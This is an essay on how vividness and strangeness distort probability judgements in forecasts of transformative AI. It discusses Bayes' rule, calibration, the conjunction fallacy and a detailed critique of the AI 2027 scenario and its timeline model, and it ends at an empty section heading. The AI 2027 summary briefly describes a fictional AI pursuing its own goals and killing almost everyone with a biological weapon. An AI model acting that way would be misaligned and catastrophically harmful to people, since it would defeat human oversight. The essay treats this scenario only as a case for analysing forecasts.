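# Felt plausibility and evidence in forecasts of transformative technology

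## What a forecast claims and what counts as support for it

Forecasting transformative technology means estimating whether and when an invention will change society about as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution did. Governments, investors and philanthropic funders use these estimates to decide what to prepare for. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main candidate at present, but most of the difficulties in forecasting are problems of probability theory and the psychology of judgement that predate AI.

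People judge a described future partly by how easily they can imagine it and accept it as real, before they weigh any evidence. That ease is felt plausibility. Evidential support is how much the available evidence raises or lowers the probability of the claim. The two often agree, but a future can be vivid and coherent with very little evidence behind it, or seem strange despite a good deal of evidence.

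### The event, the date and the number

The comparison with agriculture and industry comes from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) called AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added more specific conditions, any one of which would probably be enough. For example, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, or if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drove the transition. AI could qualify while lacking consciousness and many ordinary human abilities.

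Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI" sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds similar to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first Industrial Revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

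The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. That seems right, so two people could look at the same world in 2040 and disagree about whether such a change had happened.

Forecast dates can also be ambiguous. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). By AGI they mainly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. These events can be far apart. In American manufacturing, productivity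 gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct.

A usable forecast needs an event, a date and a probability. Karnofsky gave all three in 2016, when he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He said he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

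### Picturing it, its being possible, its being probable

"I can picture it" is a much weaker claim than "it is possible", which is much weaker than "it is probable". Writers about the future often confuse these claims. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that people in futures studies often use the three terms interchangeably, and *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* traces the confusions surrounding two of them. *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it.

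The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *(Im)Plausibility2* provides the most useful ordering of tests for possibility, from loosest to strictest. The first is logical possibility, which covers anything a person can imagine without contradiction. A perpetual-motion machine passes this test, but a circle with corners fails it. The second test, consistency with the laws of nature, rules out the perpetual-motion machine but allows time travel and a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan. The third, what human beings can actually do on this planet, rules out both. A hydrogen economy passes the third test but fails the fourth, feasibility, for as long as making the hydrogen takes more energy than the hydrogen gives back.

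Nordmann considers plausibility only after feasibility. He calls a feasible scenario plausible only if people can imagine it fairly easily and would not be terribly surprised if it happened. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once ran them, but they are not a plausible form of public transport today. Assigning a probability comes after judging plausibility, and a plausible scenario may have a low probability.

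A technology can feel plausible long before anyone has checked the physics or the cost, and ignorance can even add to the feeling. PhilPapers' *Conceivability Imagination and Possibility*, an entry in an index of philosophical writing, gives the example of water. People could conceive of water being something other than H2O because they did not yet know what it was. The same presumably applies to machines, since someone who knows little about the engineering is aware of fewer obstacles.

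Scenarios about the future can also mislead readers through what Nordmann calls plausibility squared. If people could read minds, it would be plausible for the police to arrest criminals before they committed their crimes. That inference is sound, but a reader who agrees with it may never consider how likely mind-reading is. Someone who gives the arrests a 90% chance in a world with mind-reading, and that world a 2% chance of coming about, should give the whole scenario a 1.8% chance.

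Implausibility does not refute a forecast, though. Nordmann's last category, what has really happened, includes much that once appeared improbable or even implausible, but nothing impossible. A feeling that a machine is ridiculous therefore doesn't rule it out the way a proof that it would break the laws of nature does.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Even an observation that fits a claim perfectly does not support it if it fits the claim's denial equally well.

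Bayes' rule makes this exact. The prior is the probability that a forecaster gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and evidence E,

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

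The word "likelihood" is confusing here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it an unfortunate but now unavoidable choice. A likelihood measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence, not how likely the hypothesis is.

A claim with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If a piece of evidence has a 50% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 10, and seeing that evidence raises the odds to 10 to 99. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 10/109, or about 9%. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* uses the same method to convert odds of 3 to 4 into 43%.

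Out of 2,000 claims of this sort, 20 are true and 1,980 are false. The evidence appears for 10 of the true claims (half) and 99 of the false ones (5%). Of the 109 claims with this evidence, only 10 are true.

So a claim can have strong support and still probably be false. The evidence has made it about nine times as probable as before, but the odds against it are still almost ten to one. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50%, but only if it is independent of the first. A second newspaper article based on the same press release is not independent, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

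The prior matters as much as the evidence. From even odds, the same ratio of 10 would have led to 91%, and forecasters disagree a good deal about what prior a radical claim should have. Moving between Karnofsky's two numbers, from 1% to 10%, takes a likelihood ratio of 11. A gripping story about the future does not provide that ratio if a good writer could have told it just as well whether or not that future was coming.

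Feeling and evidence can combine in four ways:

| How the claim feels | Does evidence support it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | The largest AI training runs will use more computing power in a few years than they do now. |
| Plausible | No | AI coding tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers faster. |
| Absurd | Yes | A clock that spends a year on a mountain will come back ahead of its twin at sea level. |
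| Absurd | No | A perpetual-motion machine will power a city by 2040. |

Physicists have confirmed with atomic clocks that time passes faster on a mountain, although a clock there gains only some millionths of a second a year. The claim about coding tools comes from a randomised controlled trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers took 19% longer with the tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The result is no guide to later tools, but it shows that people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup even in work they know well and have just done. Nobody has such direct knowledge of the world of 2040.

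### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, that does not prove the forecaster wrong. Checking a forecaster's probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used it to compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, with skilled human forecasters. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

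Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Confident misses are penalized heavily. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Over one wet day and one dry day, a forecaster who says 90% both times averages 0.41 (Lu's paper has 0.455, an arithmetic slip), while one who says 60% both times averages 0.26.

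Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. Ann says 30% every day. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.21 for Ann (lower is better). Carla sorts the days as Ben does and says 100% where he says 90%, and 0% where he says 10%. She is overconfident, but her score of 0.10 is only slightly worse than Ben's and far better than Ann's.

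A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score on rare events without being able to tell when they will happen. Someone who gives a transformative technology a 1% chance of arriving each year will score 0.0001 in every year when nothing arrives, and a perfect score is 0. They would have given the same 1% in the year before the steam engine. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, which is why Lu warns against comparing Brier scores directly across different sets of questions.

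Superforecasters are people with a proven record of very accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Lu's questions, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, illustrate what tournaments test. One was whether either candidate for US president would have a net favourability rating above −8 by 1 September 2024, according to a named polling site. Across Lu's questions, an average of 38 days passed between a prediction and the answer. The skill is real. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions.

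### An event that happens at most once

Little of this applies directly to a transformative event, for reasons Sarma and colleagues explain in a review. One caveat is that language models drafted most of the review's text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. Readers don't have to trust the draft to assess its argument about calibration, because they can check most of it with arithmetic.

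AGI, as they put it, is a one-time event, but calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Even a large set measures it imprecisely. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events, anything from about 61 to 79 of them happening would be unremarkable. A single event provides almost no information about calibration. Suppose Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI by 2036 is exactly 10% and a sceptic's is 1%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 in the sceptic's favour (99% to 90%), which should hardly change anyone's mind. Arrival would favour Karnofsky by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to be useful.

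There is also no stock of past AGI forecasts to grade. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, AGI had not arrived, and earlier predictions about it were mostly informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about when such AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. This is a reason to discount confident dates from experts, but it doesn't show how well calibrated anyone is today.

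Forecasters' track records on questions that have resolved might be a guide to whom to trust on longer-range ones. But a forecaster can be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a particular test by a particular year, and badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. Only the first question offers a clear criterion and quick feedback, which help forecasters find and correct their mistakes. AI researchers know the subject but aren't trained forecasters, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but usually lack expertise in AI, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group should get. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

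Unlike weather forecasts, technology forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict. Moore's law, the expectation of steady exponential growth in the number of components on a computer chip, began as an observation. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a prediction about AI attracts the money and talent that make it come true, its success partly reflects its influence, which would be hard to separate from the forecaster's foresight.

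Sarma and colleagues still see some value in forecasting. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and predictions of a specific year as a weak one, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would resolve soon enough to produce a track record. Such tournaments are probably the best option available, but they would only show who is good at forecasting milestones. Anyone who used the results to decide whom to believe about the transformative event would still be assuming that the skill carries over.

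## How a vivid, detailed story raises a probability

Without a track record to go by, people often judge a forecast of a transformative technology by the story that comes with it. A good story supplies causes, motives and dates, which help the reader see how one event could lead to the next. This makes the sequence easy to imagine, and the reader takes that ease as a sign that the events are likely.

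Adding detail to a story can make it feel more plausible, but can't make it more probable. "An AI company automates its own research in 2027" covers every way that could happen. "Chinese spies steal an AI company's best model, and the company then automates its own research in 2027" covers only some of those ways. The second claim can't be more probable than the first, even though the theft gives the company a reason to hurry. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), where A is the theft and B is the automation. A detail leaves the probability unchanged if it was certain to accompany the rest of the story, and lowers it otherwise.

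### The conjunction fallacy

Two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction rule and showed that people often break it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In their most famous problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she worried about discrimination and social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When the researchers left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. The added detail about feminism had made the claim seem more probable because it fitted the description.

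In a forecast, a plausible cause can have the same effect. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, by a factor of more than three. Students and forecasters made the same mistake with other outcomes (the averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten):

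| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (cause: earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. A story raises a listener's probability estimate most when it supplies a cause that the listener finds reasonable but would not have thought of.

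The Istanbul result shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who heard only about diplomatic relations forgot about Poland and guessed too low. If so, the story corrected an underestimate, much as listing the separate ways an event could happen tends to raise the total probability people assign to it. The mistake would then be to think that adding the invasion made the claim more likely, because anyone who gives 0.47% to an invasion followed by a break in relations must give at least 0.47% to a break in relations for any reason.

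Critics of the Linda problem have argued that it tests how people understand language more than how they reason. "Bank teller" may sound like "bank teller who is not a feminist" when it appears beside the longer option. This ambiguity can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. The fallacy also doesn't depend on the word "probable". In another experiment, students bet on sequences from a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without its first green, although any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one.

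Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that their problems were designed to produce errors and so can't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary forecasting. They also found a fairly simple way to reduce it. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures, counting those in which relations break down, and then counting how many of those breakdowns follow an invasion. However, possible futures are harder to count than men, and Tversky and Kahneman tested the method on health surveys.

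### Imagining and explaining an outcome

A story can change an estimate even without adding details to the claim. John Carroll tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll found a similar effect for a college football team's prospects, and in neither case had people received any new information about the contest.

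Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think that event more likely to happen to them. They then tried the method with householders in Arizona, some of whom heard about the advantages of cable television while others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. Subscribing is a choice, however, not a probability estimate, and imagining cable television may have made people want it more without changing any belief about what would happen.

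How easily people can imagine an event seems to affect its perceived probability more than the act of imagining it. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. So asking someone to picture a strange future could make it seem less probable.

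Not every study has reproduced Carroll's result. Levi and Pryor (1987), in *Use of the Availability Heuristic in Probability Estimates of Future Events*, asked people about a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale before it took place. Imagining one candidate winning had little effect on its own, but thinking about reasons for the win made people judge it more likely. This suggests that the explanation in a story affects people's judgments at least as much as the mental image does.

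Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) offers one explanation for the results of both kinds of experiment. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true. While they do so, they see the problem from that position, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that fits. Afterwards they drop the assumption but keep some of the confidence. Any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true should therefore raise their confidence in it. This would apply to people who spend an hour reading a long scenario, and also to its authors, who may spend a year on it.

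### Fear and hope

People also consult their feelings when they judge risks, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, although they had read nothing about the risks. They had come to like the technology more, and this affected how they judged both its benefits and its risks. But a technology with high benefits need not have low risks, since a powerful technology can easily have a lot of both.

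The feelings a story evokes can also change people's estimates of risks it never mentions. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Johnson and Tversky had people read a short newspaper account of a tragic death. The readers then gave higher estimates of how often many other dangers occur, including ones unlike that death. A happy story lowered such estimates by a comparable amount. A frightening story about AI could therefore raise someone's estimates of unrelated AI dangers, and a hopeful one about curing cancer could lower them, even if neither story contained evidence about those dangers.

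Fear responds weakly to probability. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and colleagues argued that emotional reactions depend on how vivid and how near a danger seems, and can differ from a person's own estimate of how likely it is. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid an electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

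Someone who vividly imagines an AI catastrophe may feel much the same whether its probability is 1% or 30%, which makes it hard for them to judge which number the evidence supports. Hope can similarly blur the difference between a 30% and a 90% chance of a cure. Feelings can still be evidence when they depend on the facts being judged, as an engineer's alarm does after inspecting a bridge, but not when they depend on how well a scenario is written.

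### Six likely steps

Suppose a story about AI has six steps: companies build larger data centres, their models learn to write most software, a foreign government steals one of the models, the race speeds up, the companies automate their research, and the resulting systems surpass people at everything. A reader gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the story then falls to 64% after two steps and about 26% after all six. The reader agreed with every step and may finish the story fairly convinced, but by the reader's own numbers it will probably not happen. For the whole story to have an 80% chance, each step would need about 96%.

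Each 80% figure has to be conditional on the steps before it. If those steps make research automation more likely, a reader who multiplies in its general probability instead will get an answer that is too low. The 26% also applies only to this particular story. The same ending could come about without any theft, which is one reason why multiplying steps can't by itself show that a future is unlikely.

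Tversky and Kahneman pointed out a related bias in favour of plans. A plan succeeds through a series of steps that each seem likely, so its success makes a good story. It can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. Someone who compares the story of success with any one story of failure will find success more convincing, even when the plan is just as likely to fail.

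Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't produce a realistic story either. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, explained why in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). If there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens, a writer who always picks the most likely option will leave it out every time. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story with no surprises would misrepresent a typical future. Any specific surprise the writer adds, however, will almost certainly be the wrong one.

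### The case of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a good test of these arguments because they meant it as a forecast. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and describes period by period how this might happen, through a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its work on algorithms by 50%. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and by the end of that year its systems surpass all humans at all tasks. When signs appear that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and people survive.

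The scenario also includes a 10,000-person protest in Washington and puts OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 at $35 billion. The argument doesn't depend on the protest, and including it can only lower the chance that the whole account comes true, but it helps the reader believe in the setting. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to its success.

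Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to give people something definite to disagree with, and that a future "feels more pressing or real" as a scenario than as an abstract argument. He said the team tried to make the most important points as likely as it could, but filled in details it knew were unlikely. For example, the scenario had to give the AI particular goals, and he recalled that the team gave its choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

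In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. When a forecast is spread over decades, the most likely year may have only a 15% chance. A reader who took the title to mean that AGI would probably arrive in 2027 was therefore giving that year a higher probability than the authors did.

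### The timeline model behind the story

The scenario *AI 2027* came with several research supplements, including a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) suggested that people took the scenario seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The critique then went through the model's assumptions and code.

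One version of the model starts from METR's measure of AI time horizons, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the model put the horizon at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that it would double in 4.5 months. In the faster of its two growth curves, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

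4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon has doubled infinitely many times, so the curve predicts AI that can complete tasks of any length. This date doesn't depend on where the horizon starts. One reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival time for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035.

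As titotal accepted, a curve can fail in the long run and still be a reasonable approximation for a few years. The model also switched to another method once the horizon passed a threshold. Titotal's main complaint was that the authors had little evidence for choosing this curve over many others that also grow faster than exponentially. In the original version, they also fixed the 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty, although the results depended heavily on it. One of their arguments for faster growth was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that, if this mattered at all, it meant underlying growth was slower than it looked.

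Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the criticisms, withdrew the argument about release dates and awarded titotal $500. But he did not agree that the criticisms refuted the conclusion. He argued that the data needed to test every part of the model didn't exist, and that leaving out factors that probably mattered would have made the forecast worse. An updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, with a chance of about 25% to 40% that they would arrive by the end of 2027. He agreed that the number of parameters set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast.

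titotal has the stronger argument about the growth curve. The model mostly expressed the authors' judgement in mathematical form, so it wasn't independent of the story as evidence, and a reader impressed by both was largely counting the same judgement twice. That judgement still deserves some weight because informed people with relevant experience made it, but it doesn't deserve the extra weight that readers may give to a graph.

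AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group acknowledged that December that its forecasts relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the reasons were measurements, such as METR's finding that time horizons were growing faster than before. Another was that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody else can check the size of that adjustment, though he may well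 have been right to make it.

### Grading the scenario

A scenario with dates and numbers can be publicly shown to be wrong. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and put progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. AI Futures Project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though it found that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, rather than the predicted three to nine.

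The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Nearly half of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for preferring the lower figure is sensible, but they chose the method while grading their own predictions. In a later discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

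If everything kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period between fully automated coding and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That calculation assumes that the scenario is right about everything except speed, and the grades for 2025 provide little support for this. The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely extended existing trends, and the authors had warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after that. A sceptic who expected AI to improve steadily and then level off could have made many of the same predictions for 2025, so their success barely favours either view over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Some of the predictions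 were also too easy to provide much evidence. For example, the authors noted that their description of how companies train their models was already accurate at publication.

Other parts of the story may be impossible to grade in time. The scenario's two endings depend on whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. One reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade that until something goes wrong.

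### What a scenario is good for

Writers can learn from a story even if it is very unlikely to come true. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write an ending in which the world slows down for long enough to make AI safe even if the problem proves difficult. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because international politics had to go better than they could believe. In the good ending they published, people are lucky that a few months are enough. Writing out who would have to agree to what, and when, exposed the assumption that international politics would go well, which an abstract recommendation to slow down could have hidden. The team may have failed partly because of the limits of their imagination, but other people can now try to write that ending.

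Scenarios also prompt rival forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a critic who thought *AI 2027* was very inaccurate, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. People will be able to check this point of disagreement fairly soon.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised it as almost entirely right but listed some misses: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. Both events came sooner than he expected, whereas events in 2025 mostly came later. Scott Alexander, who published this praise on his own blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The example is also selected for its success, since few people remember the scenarios from 2021 that failed. Still, getting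 several specific developments roughly right years in advance is better evidence of skill than a well-told story is.

Reading several contrasting scenarios should inflate the perceived probability of any one of them less than reading it alone would. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained one outcome became less biased towards it after they considered another plausible outcome, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. The two endings of *AI 2027* offer some contrast, and Lifland said that the team included the second partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was too confident in the first. But the endings share a timeline up to the committee's vote, so someone who reads both considers two possibilities for who controls superhuman AI while still assuming that it arrives in 2027.

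*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats the arrival of advanced AI as one of its variables. The team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, agree to binding limits. The answers can be combined in 2⁹, or 512, ways. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and published five scenarios. Starting with all the combinations forces writers to consider futures they would never have thought of as stories, and to give a reason for dropping them.

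CFG describes its five scenarios as "not predictive", and they do not each have a 20% chance. The team left out some futures for reasons unrelated to probability, including one in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It did not consider this future unlikely, but thought that scenarios with misuse would be more useful to policymakers. That choice is reasonable for planning, but a reader who estimated the chance of misuse from how often it appears in the set would get too high a number.

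## How strangeness lowers a probability, tested against past technology forecasts

People may judge a forecast less likely because it is strange, much as they may judge one more likely because it is vivid. They find the future it describes hard to imagine, and they hold this against it before they look at any evidence. Someone who hears that machines will soon do most scientific research may simply answer that the idea is absurd. People have good reason to keep giving that answer because it is right about most strange claims, but it is hard to tell when it is wrong.

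### The absurdity heuristic

People tend to judge an event less likely the less it resembles what they consider typical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, called this the absurdity heuristic in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). It leads people not to expect water to flow uphill, an egg to unscramble itself or a dead person to come back to life, and Yudkowsky included thinking machines among his examples. He saw it as the reverse of the representativeness heuristic, which makes a claim seem more probable when it fits a description, as "active in the feminist movement" fit the description of Linda.

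Yudkowsky also suspected that people object more strongly when a strange claim is part of a plan or a possible swindle. Someone who reports a little blue man walking down the street sounds odd, but it is alarming if they plan to jump off a cliff and expect him to catch them. Yudkowsky thought forecasts of future technology often provoke the stronger reaction. He cited no experiment, but the idea makes sense, since people who make such forecasts often want money or new laws.

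The shortcut saves a lot of work. Nearly everything people drop does fall, and nobody has time to inspect every supposed perpetual-motion machine. Yudkowsky objected to using the shortcut in only three kinds of situation.

Calculation should override a general impression when somebody understands the underlying laws well enough to work out the answer. A person who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should trust that result over the impression that objects fall. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of misleading investors by promising that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. His accusers called the promise absurd, though whether it could be done was a question for physics and engineering.

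People also misuse the shortcut when they reject abstract evidence, such as a set of statistical studies, because the conclusion sounds wrong. Yudkowsky's example was studies finding that extra spending on medicine has no effect, which clashes with the everyday rule that medicine cures people. The example is contentious because a reader might have better reasons than strangeness to doubt those studies, but strangeness alone isn't enough reason to reject them.

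Sounding absurd is weaker evidence against long-range forecasts, which matter most for transformative technology. Over fifty years or so, the surface features of ordinary life change so much that an accurate description of the future would usually sound absurd. Suppose that 80% of false claims about the future sound absurd, but only 2% of true claims about next year do. By Bayes' rule, sounding absurd then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.80, or 1/40, and cuts the odds of a claim about next year by a factor of 40. If 60% of true claims about the world in fifty years sound absurd, the ratio is 0.60/0.80, and the odds fall by only a quarter. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly complained that Yudkowsky had assumed which features of the world stay stable, and for how long.

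Yudkowsky still accepted limits on what could happen. He pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, none of the surprising events of the twentieth century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew about in 1850. Another commenter replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. So even a well-established law may need some revision, but it is still a much better reason to reject a forecast than a feeling that the forecast is silly.

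### Every argument stops somewhere

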